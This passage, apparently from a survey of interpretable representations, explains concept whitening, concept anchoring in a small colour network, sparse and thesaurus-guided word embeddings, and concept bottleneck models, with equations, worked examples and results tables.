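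Let $z$ be a layer's activation vector, $\mu$ its average over the data and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. Whitening computes

$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

After this step every unit has a variance of 1 and no two units are correlated. Both properties survive any rotation, so the method is free to choose one that suits the concepts. The layer's output is $Q^\top \psi(z)$, where the columns $q_1, q_2, \dots$ of $Q$ are the new axes, at right angles to one another. For each concept $j$ there are $n_j$ example images with activations $z_i^{(j)}$, and the method looks for

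$$\max_{Q}\ \sum_{j} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i=1}^{n_j} q_j^\top \psi\big(z_i^{(j)}\big) \qquad \text{with } Q^\top Q = I$$

In words, axis $j$ should point as far as possible towards the examples of concept $j$.

The mixed layer from the first section is a two-dimensional example. Its first unit adds hooked bill and grass, and its second unit subtracts grass from hooked bill. If the four kinds of photograph are equally common, the average is $(1, 0)$, each unit has a variance of one half, and the units are uncorrelated. Whitening therefore subtracts the average and multiplies by $\sqrt{2}$. On average, the examples of "grass" then lie towards the lower right and those of "hooked bill" towards the upper right, so the best rotation turns both axes clockwise by 45 degrees.

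| Photograph | Mixed layer | After whitening | After rotation (grass, hooked bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hooked bill, no grass | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (−1, 1) |
| grass, no hooked bill | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (1, −1) |
| both | (2, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |
| neither | (0, 0) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Each axis now carries one concept, with 1 for present and −1 for absent.

Chen and colleagues trained the network on its main task while holding $Q$ fixed. After every 20 batches, they held the network fixed and adjusted $Q$ on the concept examples, which could come from a different image collection. The concept examples therefore only turn the axes and don't directly teach the earlier layers to detect anything.

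When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer of an 18-layer network, the images highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects against blue, and those highest on the "bed" axis had warm colours. The second layer could not detect aeroplanes, so the rotation aligned the axis with the closest feature that the layer could compute. In the sixteenth layer, the top images showed the named objects.

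### Accuracy and purity after whitening

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They took networks that had already finished training, replaced one normalisation layer and trained for one more pass through the data. The concepts were objects cropped from other photographs, three at a time. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
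|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point. But even nine is few for layers with up to hundreds of axes, and Chen and colleagues did not show what would happen if most axes had to represent named concepts.

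Purity here is how often an image of a concept scores higher on that concept's axis than an image of some other object. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the sixteenth layer of ResNet18, purity was 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed". In the second layer, it was 0.818, 0.757 and 0.692. Across 14 concepts, the whitened axes were generally purer than directions fitted to an already trained network, and purer than the best single unit of an ordinary network.

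Chen and colleagues also compared whitening with ordinary inner supervision, in which an added loss trains some of the units to classify the concepts. They measured the cosine between activation vectors for images of different concepts, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It averaged about 0.74 in the ordinary network, about 0.74 with the added loss, and 0.05 with whitening. A layer can learn to tell concepts apart while their vectors still point in similar directions. Whitening has a built-in advantage on this measure because it centres and decorrelates the activations, but the comparison shows that training on concept labels alone doesn't bring the vectors close to right angles.

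Right angles become a problem when the concepts themselves occur together. Suppose a collection of ten photographs has four with both hooked bill and grass, four with neither, and one with each property alone. The two concepts now have a correlation of 0.6, but whitening still requires uncorrelated axes. Working through the same steps gives

$$\text{hooked-bill axis} = 2.37 \times \text{hooked bill} - 0.79 \times \text{grass} - 0.79$$

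so a hooked bill on bare rock scores 1.58, while the same bill on a lawn scores only 0.79. The axis depends partly on grass. The purity measure would miss this completely, because every photograph with a hooked bill still scores higher than every photograph without one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict for related concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest grouping such concepts and decorrelating only between groups. Each group would then have its own set of axes, and the concepts within it could overlap.

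### Anchoring red

Both methods constrain a whole layer. If someone cares about only a few concepts, it may be enough to fix where the layer represents those and leave the others unconstrained. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this with colours. Their network, which has about 260 adjustable weights, receives a colour as three numbers (red, green and blue), turns it into four numbers and reconstructs the colour from those. It rescales the four numbers to a vector $\hat z$ of length 1, so every colour becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in four dimensions.

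The task loss is the reconstruction error. A separation penalty, the average of $(\hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j)^{100}$ over pairs of colours in a batch, keeps different colours from bunching together. Because of the large exponent it only affects pairs that are almost aligned: a cosine of 0.99 costs 0.37, but a cosine of 0.9 costs less than 0.0001. Then comes the selective part. For colours with the label "red", and only for those, training adds

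$$\Omega_{\text{red}} = 1 - \hat z \cdot v, \qquad v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$$

which is zero when the colour sits exactly at the anchor point $v$. In some runs, another selective penalty pulled vivid colours towards the plane of the first two dimensions.

Red settled near its anchor, with similar colours around it, including many that never received the label. When an added penalty pulled vivid colours towards a plane, the hues formed a colour wheel. In an earlier, exploratory version of the experiment, the other primary and secondary colours sat at regular intervals around a circle, although only red had a fixed place on it. The penalty imposed the plane, but the order of the hues came from the reconstruction task.

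Fraser and Wielopolski stress how few labels this took: about 83 in 96,064 training samples, or 0.09 per cent. The labels were assigned at random, and even pure red got the label only 8 per cent of the time. However, the samples appear to be repeated draws from a grid of just 512 colours. If so, the labelling formula implies that roughly 30 colours, or 6 per cent of the grid, got the label at least once. The 0.09 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many distinct examples a person would have to label.

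Knowing where red lies makes it possible to remove it. *Suppression* subtracts the part of $\hat z$ that points towards the anchor each time the network runs. *Weight ablation* permanently sets to zero all weights into and out of the first dimension. The increases in reconstruction error were:

| Colour | Suppression | Ablation | Ablation after isolating red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
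| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Always answering middle grey would give an error of 0.25 for red, and answering a random colour would give 0.33 on average, so both interventions removed red almost entirely. Ablation also destroyed cyan, which the network had encoded as a large negative value on the same axis because it lies opposite red on the colour wheel. Suppression left cyan intact because it acts only on values that point towards red. To make ablation selective, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a slightly larger network with five dimensions and added penalties that pushed all colours off the red axis early in training, before the anchor penalty pulled red back onto it.

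For each experiment, they trained 60 networks, and the table shows the one with the most selective intervention among those with the best trade-offs. Across all 60, suppression was consistently selective, while the selectivity of ablation varied considerably more. They also had to raise and lower the penalties during training on hand-tuned schedules, and found no fixed penalty weights that worked well.

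It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a larger network. Colours have only three dimensions, and it is clear which ones are similar. Fraser and Wielopolski expect language to need more labels. They also point out that many anchors might interfere with one another, and that a language model might bypass the anchored position through the connections that carry information around individual layers.

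### What remains hidden

The methods differ in which part of the network can be changed by training on the concept labels, and in how much information can reach the output without passing through a named concept.

| Method | What the concept labels train | What reaches later layers without a name |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic bottleneck with labels | the inserted layer only | no separate channel, but possibly extra detail in the scores |
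| Semantic bottleneck without labels | nothing | everything, until someone names the channels |
| Concept whitening | the rotation of the axes | all axes beyond the chosen few |
| Sparse concept anchoring | the encoder | every direction without an anchor |

The unnamed axes can matter more than the named ones. Chen and colleagues used concept whitening in a network trained to detect malignant growths in skin images, with "age under 20" and "size of at least 10 mm" as concepts. They measured the importance of each of 512 axes by shuffling its values between images and recording how much the loss rose. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The size axis mattered more than most, but the most important axis had no concept assigned to it. They looked at the images that activated it most and judged that it responded to the borders of the growths, which doctors also use in diagnosis.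 They suggested adding irregular borders as a concept, which a physician would need to label.

Even if every channel is named correctly, the layers after it may be hard to follow. In *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, Marcos (2020) raises this objection to the original semantic bottleneck networks, where a highly non-linear decoder connects the concepts to the output. An engineer can see that the network found a wheel and a torso, and can change either value and rerun the decoder, but cannot tell from the weights how the two combine into "rider". A single linear layer would solve that problem, but a wheel would then count the same whether or not there was a torso above it. Marcos proposes a compromise in which the model combines attributes into small groups and then answers using only the few most relevant groups.

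## Sparse interpretable word embeddings

Much of the early work on interpretable word vectors used sparsity instead of labels because it is less obvious which concepts describe a word such as "remote" or "bass" than which describe an image. In an image, people can label visible features, such as the wheels in a street scene or the colour of a bird's wing.

Systems such as GloVe learn word vectors from text, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. GloVe minimises

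$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\big(w_i \cdot \tilde w_j + b_i + \tilde b_j - \log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

Here $X_{ij}$ counts how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and $\tilde w_j$ is a second vector for word $j$ as a neighbour. The $b$ terms are constants, and $f$ limits the influence of rare pairs. If two words often occur together, their vectors end up with a large dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

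### Why a single dimension means little

Subramanian and colleagues looked at the GloVe dimensions with the largest values for "mathematics". One of them had "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational" among its top words. GloVe's training gives it no reason to do better. Let $A$ be any rotation of the space, that is, a matrix with $AA^\top = I$. For two word vectors $u$ and $v$, written as rows,

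$$(uA)(vA)^\top = uAA^\top v^\top = uv^\top$$

so rotating every vector changes no dot product, no length and no cosine. GloVe's loss depends on the vectors only through dot products, so it stays the same too. *Word Embeddings* (2020) adds that training starts from random numbers, which means that each run ends up in an arbitrary orientation.

The table shows two-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of six words. In the middle column, one dimension stands for fish and the other for music. The right-hand column shows the same vectors rotated by about 37 degrees.

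| Word | (fish, music) | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| salmon | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| trout | (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| violin | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| guitar | (0, 2) | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| bass | (2, 1) | (1.0, 2.0) |
| scale | (1, 2) | (−0.4, 2.2) |

The rotation leaves every similarity unchanged. For example, the cosine between "salmon" and "bass" is 0.89 in both columns. But after the rotation, the top words on the second dimension are "scale", "bass", "guitar" and "trout", and nobody could give that dimension a sensible name.

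Some orientations of the axes are easier to interpret than others. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) compares the GloVe vectors of "ultraviolet" and "light" along two sets of axes that differ only by a rotation, so the cosine similarity is the same in both. Most of it comes from five axes in one set, whose top words are "salts", "proteins", "spacecraft", "light" and "virus", while in the other set it comes from many small contributions.

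Rotation may still have limits as a remedy. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) scores dimension $k$ by whether words with large values on it are also similar overall:

$$\text{interp}_k = \sum_{i,j} W_{ik} W_{jk}\,(W_i \cdot W_j)$$

where $W_i$ is the vector of word $i$. Added up over all dimensions, this gives $\sum_{i,j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$, which no rotation can change. On this measure, a rotation can make one dimension more readable only at the expense of others. The result depends on the measure, though. Counting non-zero entries in the toy vocabulary gives 8 before the rotation and 12 after it.

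### What non-negativity and sparsity rule out

If all values must be zero or positive, "salmon" and "violin" must each lie on an axis, because they are at right angles and the region without negative values is exactly a quarter turn wide. The only remaining choice is which axis represents fish and which represents music. Non-negativity alone therefore fixes the toy vocabulary's coordinates up to that choice, but only because the vocabulary contains words that are purely about fish and words that are purely about music.

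Without "violin" and "guitar", the other four word vectors could be rotated by up to 26 degrees without any value going below zero. But they have 6 non-zero entries in their original position and at least 7 at any other angle, so a sparsity penalty on non-zero entries favours the original position.

Subramanian and colleagues also give a psychological argument for both constraints. They cite studies in which people asked to list the properties of things tended to name a few characteristic ones and leave out what was absent. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges, but probably not that it lacks a Statue of Liberty.

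Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied both constraints in 2012, in a method called non-negative sparse embedding, which factorises a large table of word co-occurrences. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, instead started from finished word vectors $x_i$ and looked for longer, sparse vectors $a_i$ that could rebuild them:

$$\min_{D,\,a}\ \sum_i \|x_i - D a_i\|^2 + \lambda \|a_i\|_1 + \tau \|D\|^2$$

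The matrix $D$ turns a sparse vector back into an ordinary one, and $\|a_i\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $a_i$, keeps most entries at zero. The last term stops the method from shrinking $a_i$ and enlarging $D$ to compensate. The method turned GloVe vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, 91 per cent of them zeros. Across seven tests and four kinds of starting vector, the sparse vectors scored 4.2 points higher on average than the originals. Non-negative versions with every positive value replaced by 1 scored 4.8 points higher, so the size of the positive values hardly mattered for these tests.

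### The three parts of SPINE's loss

SPINE, by Subramanian and colleagues, also rebuilds finished vectors, but with an autoencoder. For a word vector $x$ it computes

$$z = \text{cap}(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \tilde x = zW_o + b_o$$

where cap replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The 1,000 numbers in $z$ are the new word vector, and all of them lie between 0 and 1. The loss has three parts:

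$$L = RL + \lambda_1\, ASL + \lambda_2\, PSL$$

The *reconstruction loss* is the average squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, so $z$ has to retain the content of $x$:

$$RL = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal D} \|x - \tilde x\|^2$$

$\mathcal D$ is the set of word vectors. Subramanian and colleagues added random noise to the input during training, which made the resulting vectors 6 per cent sparser at a similar reconstruction loss.

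The *average sparsity loss* limits how active each unit $h$ is over the whole vocabulary:

$$ASL = \sum_h \max(0,\ \rho_h - \rho^*)^2$$

Here $\rho_h$ is the unit's average activation and $\rho^*$ is a target, which Subramanian and colleagues set to 0.15. A unit whose average is below the target incurs no penalty.

A unit can meet this target without being sparse, for example by taking the value 0.15 for every word. The *partial sparsity loss* makes that expensive:

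$$PSL = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal D}\sum_h z_h(1 - z_h)$$

Each term is zero when $z_h$ is 0 or 1 and largest when it is one half. A unit that is 0.15 for every word adds about 0.13, while a unit that is 1 for 15 per cent of the words and 0 for the rest adds nothing. The gradient pushes values below one half toward 0 and values above one half toward 1. With this term, the vectors were 22 per cent sparser for GloVe and 67 per cent sparser for word2vec, another system for learning word vectors, at comparable reconstruction losses.

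Subramanian and colleagues also tried penalising the sum of absolute values, as in the method by Faruqui and colleagues, but this gave less coherent dimensions at the same reconstruction loss. They point out that this penalty ignores how activity is distributed across units. With two units, for example, the sum of activations is the same whether one is on for every word and the other for none, or each is on for half of the words. The average sparsity loss is about 0.72 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so it favours units that distinguish between words.

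SPINE uses no concept labels, so a person has to read the top words of each dimension to find out what it might mean. When SPINE was trained on word2vec embeddings, the most active dimensions for "remote" had top words such as "villages" and "huts", "mountainous" and "hilly", and "button" and "click". Separate dimensions thus cover different senses of the word.

The dimensions became less coherent with 500 units and more coherent with 2,000 or more, but with 2,000 or more the vectors did much worse in other tasks. Subramanian and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every word has its own unit. Each dimension would then be perfectly clear, but the vectors would contain nothing about how words relate to one another.

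### Finding the word that does not belong

Subramanian and colleagues measured readability with the word intrusion test, which *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced for models that sort texts into topics. A participant sees five words in random order. Four are the top words of one dimension, and the fifth, the intruder, ranks in the bottom half of that dimension but in the top tenth of another. If the dimension has a recognisable theme, participants should identify the intruder more often than the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

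Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 dimensions of each kind of vector. Three online workers answered each question, and the majority answer was used. They also used the vectors in seven other tests, most of which require a classifier to sort texts. The "sparse" columns show results for the method by Faruqui and colleagues.

| Test | GloVe | sparse | SPINE | word2vec | sparse | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
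| Word intrusion | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |
| Sentiment | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| Type of question | 82.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Sports news | 95.5 | 95.6 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| Religion news | 79.4 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Computer news | 71.7 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Grouping in noun phrases | 73.1 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
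| Word similarity | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

SPINE's main achievement is its intrusion scores. The original vectors scored barely above guessing, as one would expect from the rotation argument. All three workers agreed on nearly half of the questions for SPINE and about a fifth of those for the original vectors.

The other results only partly support the abstract's claim that SPINE outperforms popular embeddings. SPINE beats the original vectors in six of the seven tests when it starts from GloVe, but in only three when it starts from word2vec. In both cases it loses on word similarity, the only one of these tests that uses the vectors directly instead of training a classifier on them. Part of the gain in the other tests may come from SPINE's larger number of dimensions, which gives a classifier more features to use.

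The comparison is also a little unfair to the older sparse vectors. Faruqui and colleagues had found that their method worked best on GloVe with 3,000 dimensions, but Subramanian and colleagues ran it with 1,000 to match SPINE. In their own intrusion test, Faruqui and colleagues reported 71 per cent for sparse vectors and 57 per cent for the original ones. That test used only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each kind of vector, and the original vectors also scored far higher in it than in the SPINE study, so the two studies' scores are hard to compare.

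Another limitation of the test is that it uses only the top four words of each dimension. A dimension whose top words are all about villages can pass even if its middle values follow no pattern.

### Following a thesaurus

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, chose the meaning of each dimension in advance. They took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, such as WARFARE, FOOD and TEACHING, and assigned one group to each of 300 dimensions. Then they trained GloVe from the start with an additional term:

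$$J_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\Big[(\dots)^2 + k\Big(\sum_{l:\, i \in F_l} g(w_{i,l}) + \sum_{l:\, j \in F_l} g(\tilde w_{j,l})\Big)\Big]$$

The dots stand for GloVe's own bracket, $F_l$ is the word group for dimension $l$, and $k$, set to 0.1, is the weight of the new term. The function $g$ falls as its input rises:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 e^{-2x} & x < 0.5 \\ \dfrac{1}{4e\,x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

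If "battle" has a low value on the WARFARE dimension, $g$ is large and the gradient pushes the value up. The slope of $g$ is −1 at zero and about −0.02 at 2, so the push fades as the value rises. This is inner supervision in the sense of the first section. Rotating all the vectors leaves GloVe's part of the loss unchanged but generally changes the new part, so the thesaurus fixes the orientation.

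Only about 16,000 of the 288,000 words in the vocabulary appear in any group, and the new term acts directly on fewer than 0.05 per cent of the numbers in the word vectors. Words outside a group can still rank high on its dimension because GloVe gives similar vectors to words that occur together. "Insurgency" and "mujahideen", for example, rank high on the WARFARE dimension although neither is in its group. Unrelated words can rank high for the same reason. On the TASTE dimension, "polish" ranks first, and "kraków" and "warsaw" are near the top. Şenel and colleagues think that GloVe linked "taste" with "polish", and the spelling "polish" with Polish cities.

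Five people took a word intrusion test on all 300 dimensions. They found the intruder in about 28 per cent of cases for ordinary GloVe and 71 per cent for the thesaurus version, where individual results ranged from 57 to 81 per cent. Şenel and colleagues also used an automatic score based on 110 word categories from *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017). It measures roughly how much of a category appears among the words with the highest or lowest values in a dimension.

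| Vectors | Category score | Word similarity | Semantic analogies | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29 | 0.552 | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| GloVe with the thesaurus term | 65 | 0.579 | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| GloVe projected onto the groups | 65 | 0.252 | 12.4% | 77.3% |
| SPINE | – | 0.207 | 17.1% | 74.1% |
| word2vec | – | 0.614 | 81.0% | 77.9% |

For the third row, Şenel and colleagues skipped the new training and projected finished GloVe vectors onto the average vector of each thesaurus group. By the automatic score, the resulting dimensions were as readable as those trained with the labels, and more readable (54 against 46) when the minimum category size was ten words instead of five. But the projection ruined the similarities between words, so the main benefit of training with the labels was that it preserved them. The improvement in sentiment classification is doubtful, because the same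 paper lists 77.3 per cent for what seem to be the same GloVe vectors, which would leave a gain of about one point.

Şenel and colleagues conclude from SPINE's low scores in this comparison that it makes embeddings readable by losing the meaning of the words. The scores may also be low because the settings don't suit the larger vocabulary. Subramanian and colleagues had trained SPINE on 15,000 common words, while Şenel and colleagues trained it on all 288,000, about 19 times as many, without retuning the original paper's settings.

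The thesaurus labels also describe the 300 dimensions only partly. The new term only raises the values of words in a dimension's group, without limiting the values of other words or giving negative values a meaning. Every dimension has a label, and the vectors still capture similarities as well as ordinary GloVe vectors do, so the labeled dimensions must also encode the other information GloVe learned. *Interpretable Word Embeddings via Informative Priors* (2019) reports that a method tying chosen dimensions to concepts such as gender and sentiment also isolates those concepts incompletely.

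### From words to whole texts

All these methods give "bass" a single vector for both the fish and the instrument. Newer models can take context into account because they compute a vector for a whole sentence or document. Search engines compare such vectors to find relevant texts. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for explaining why two texts receive a high similarity score.

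Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, use an approach similar to SPINE's. They take sentence vectors of 1,024 numbers from a model called E5 and train an autoencoder with 12,288 units to rebuild them. Instead of using SPINE's sparsity penalties, the autoencoder keeps the 32 most active units for each sentence and sets the rest to zero. The rebuilt vectors retain about 93 per cent of the variation in the originals. A language model then proposes a name for a unit, such as "Critical Reception of Media" or "Reference to Number 21", based on the ten sentences that activate it most.

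Context does not always separate the senses of a word. For example, one unit responds to the football club Ajax, a ship called Ajax and the Greek hero. Many units are also extremely specialised, with the median unit active for roughly 40 of the collection's 3.8 million sentences, or about one in 100,000.

Shin and Kim also edited the vectors. For a query about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery, they set a unit named "Industrial Safety" to zero. The previous top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes in regulations rose in the ranking. This shows that the unit affects the search, but a few examples are not enough to establish how often editing a unit has the effect its name suggests.

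*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly uses units from sparse autoencoders trained on language models' internal activations. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, learn a small set of yes-or-no dimensions from finished text vectors, again without labels. In a collection of texts from several sources, the most common patterns mostly identified which source a text came from. This regularity is real, but probably not one a reader would be looking for.

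Other researchers start from named dimensions. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Benara and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues in which each dimension is a yes-or-no question. For the questions "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it describe research?", a report of a medical study might get the vector (1, 0, 1).

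Oda and colleagues find useful questions by sorting 6.8 million texts into clusters and having a language model write ten questions per cluster that should get a "yes" for texts in that cluster and a "no" for others. They remove near-duplicates and have the language model answer each remaining question for 100 texts. For each question, they then train a small model to predict these answers from an ordinary text vector. Each small model is in effect a probe, and training it doesn't change the system that produces the vectors. But a search then uses only the predicted answers, so they form a bottleneck.

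People can't read thousands of answers, so Oda and colleagues arrange the questions in levels, from general to specific, and count how many questions a person would have to read to see what two texts have in common. Increasing the total from 3,462 questions to 13,914 raised this count considerably but improved the search results only slightly. Replacing each specific question with a related general one from the level above lowered the count without affecting the results, because the search still used the specific answers.

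The results were best when a dimension counted as "yes" above a predicted probability of about 0.3, so some of the ones in a vector stand for questions where the small model predicted that "no" was more likely. Oda and colleagues warn that with a very low threshold, people may disagree with the model's "yes" more often. A higher threshold would bring the answers closer to their plain meaning and leave fewer "yes" answers to read, but it made the vectors less useful for comparing texts.

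## Where the concept labels come from

Labelling by hand takes a lot of work. The attribute labels for the bird collection required almost 3.7 million separate judgements, and few other collections have similar labels. Knab and colleagues distinguish deciding which concepts the model should use from deciding which examples contain each concept. Researchers have tried to automate the second decision, and often the first as well.

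### Labelling a tenth of the images

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, used hand labels for a small share of the images and estimated the rest. They kept a fixed list of concepts, and every training image still came with its class, such as the species of bird. Their method, SSCBM, finds the labelled images that look most like an unlabelled one and averages their labels, giving closer images more weight:

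$$\tilde c_j = \frac{\sum_i c_j^{(i)}/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to labelled image $i$ (one minus the cosine between the two image vectors). If the three nearest images are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and only the first and third show a hooked bill, the estimate for "hooked bill" is $(10 + 2.5)/(10 + 5 + 2.5)$, or 0.71.

Similar images don't always share a concept, so SSCBM makes a second estimate. The network learns a vector for each concept and compares it with the image features at every location. If the average similarity passes a threshold, the concept counts as present. An extra loss penalises disagreement between the two estimates.

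With concept labels on 10 per cent of the images, SSCBM ended on average 2.44 percentage points below the best fully labelled baseline in concept accuracy and 3.93 points below it in task accuracy, according to the abstract. The baseline is a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The individual results give a task gap of 3.79 points, and they vary a lot between collections:

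| Collection | Concepts, all labels | Concepts, 10% | Task, all labels | Task, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 96.4% | 90.9% | 79.8% | 67.7% |
| Animals | 95.9% | 96.5% | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Blood cells | 95.3% | 94.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Skin lesions | 77.2% | 73.7% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

The loss on bird species was 12 points, larger than the average. The 90.9 per cent for bird concepts is also less impressive than it looks. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of the labels in this collection are positive, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 80 per cent of the time. When Hu and colleagues removed the estimate based on image locations, concept accuracy fell to 80.6 per cent, hardly better than that. Removing the nearest-neighbour estimate made almost no difference with 10 per cent of the labels, but it lowered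 task accuracy by nearly seven points when only one photograph per species had labels.

The bird test may also be too easy. If it used the species-wide labels that Koh and colleagues introduced, all photographs of a species share the same concept labels. A program could copy them from a few labelled photographs to the rest, because the species of every training photograph is known. The animal attributes also describe whole species. The skin lesion results probably better show what happens when concepts differ within a class, and there the missing labels lowered the score by almost six points.

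### Scoring images against words

Most other methods detect concepts with an image-text model, usually CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP is trained on pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. The cosine between a photograph's vector and the vector for the words "hooked bill" can therefore serve as a concept value, and nobody has to label the photograph.

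Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, add a bottleneck to a trained network. For each concept, such as "hooked bill", the method fits a linear classifier to the network's activations on example images with and without the concept. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. A new image's value for the concept is the length of its activation vector along that direction, and a linear predictor learns to predict the answer from these values. This needs far fewer labels than a full bottleneck, because the examples only have to determine one direction per concept. If there are no examples, text vectors from CLIP can replace the fitted directions.

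Label-free CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues, also automates the choice of concepts. Given the class names, the language model GPT-3 lists concepts that could help to recognise each class. CLIP then scores every training image against every concept. A new linear layer on top of an ordinary image network learns to reproduce these scores, and a sparse linear predictor learns to predict the class from the layer's output. CLIP is needed only during training.

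LaBo, which Yang and colleagues presented in *Language in a Bottle* (2022), has a language model write descriptive phrases for each class and selects a varied set that distinguishes the classes from one another. It gives CLIP's scores directly to the predictor, without training an encoder of its own. Among its top phrases for "badger" is "black-and-white striped fur", which a person can check in a photograph. But one of its top phrases for "water buffalo" is "heaviest living species of bovid", which no photograph shows. CLIP may still give that phrase a high score on pictures of water buffaloes because it occurs in texts about them, and the concept is then little more than another name for the class.

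VLG-CBM, by Srivastava, Yan and Weng, tries to tie each concept to something visible. It gives the concepts to Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and returns boxes around the matching parts of an image, each with a confidence value. The method discards low-confidence boxes, uses the rest to label each concept as present or absent in an image, and trains an image network on those labels. It can also train on the cropped boxes, so that a concept's value depends less on the background. People can check the labels by looking at the boxes. If the box for "hooked bill" surrounds a branch, the label is wrong. But Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that this approach cannot capture abstract or contextual concepts, which have no particular place in the image.

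*Discover-then-Name* (2024) first trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features and then names each unit, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words. The unit named "asleep", for example, responds to sleeping animals of different species. But an expert who needs a particular concept cannot specify it in advance.

### A narrowing gap in accuracy

These methods have come close to the accuracy of models without a bottleneck. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) compares several of them and a new method, PCBM-ReD, on the same small version of CLIP. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes. The linear probe predicts the class directly from CLIP's image vector.

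| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 84.5% | 56.0% | 63.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 62.4% |
| Discover-then-Name | 87.6% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Linear probe | 88.8% | 70.1% | 72.1% |

Figures from the original papers are harder to compare because the underlying image networks differ. For example, the Label-free CBM paper reports 74.3 per cent for birds, 12 points more than in this table. Gong and colleagues used a larger CLIP model and 11 collections, and report average accuracies of 85.7 per cent for LaBo, 87.0 for PCBM-ReD and 87.4 for the linear probe.

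PCBM-ReD almost matches the linear probe because its predictor learns from approximations of the image vectors that the probe uses. A sparse autoencoder first finds recurring patterns in the image vectors. Language models that can process images then describe these patterns and discard descriptions that are not useful or that refer to something not visible. PCBM-ReD rebuilds each image vector as a weighted sum of a few concepts' text vectors, and the more accurate the rebuilt vector, the closer the predictor can come to the linear probe. The result shows that a few text vectors can approximate an image vector well enough for prediction, but it does not show that the weight for "white bellies" is high only when the bird has a white belly.

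### Random words as concepts

Tapli and colleagues tested how much concept names matter by replacing sensible concepts with either random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "hboxpfschan", or terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. On ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, bottleneck models using either list still classified more than 85 per cent of the images correctly.

The explanation is that the concept layer and the predictor are both linear here, so together they act as one linear layer. If $h$ is the image network's activation vector, $W_c$ computes the concept values and $W_f$ the class scores, then

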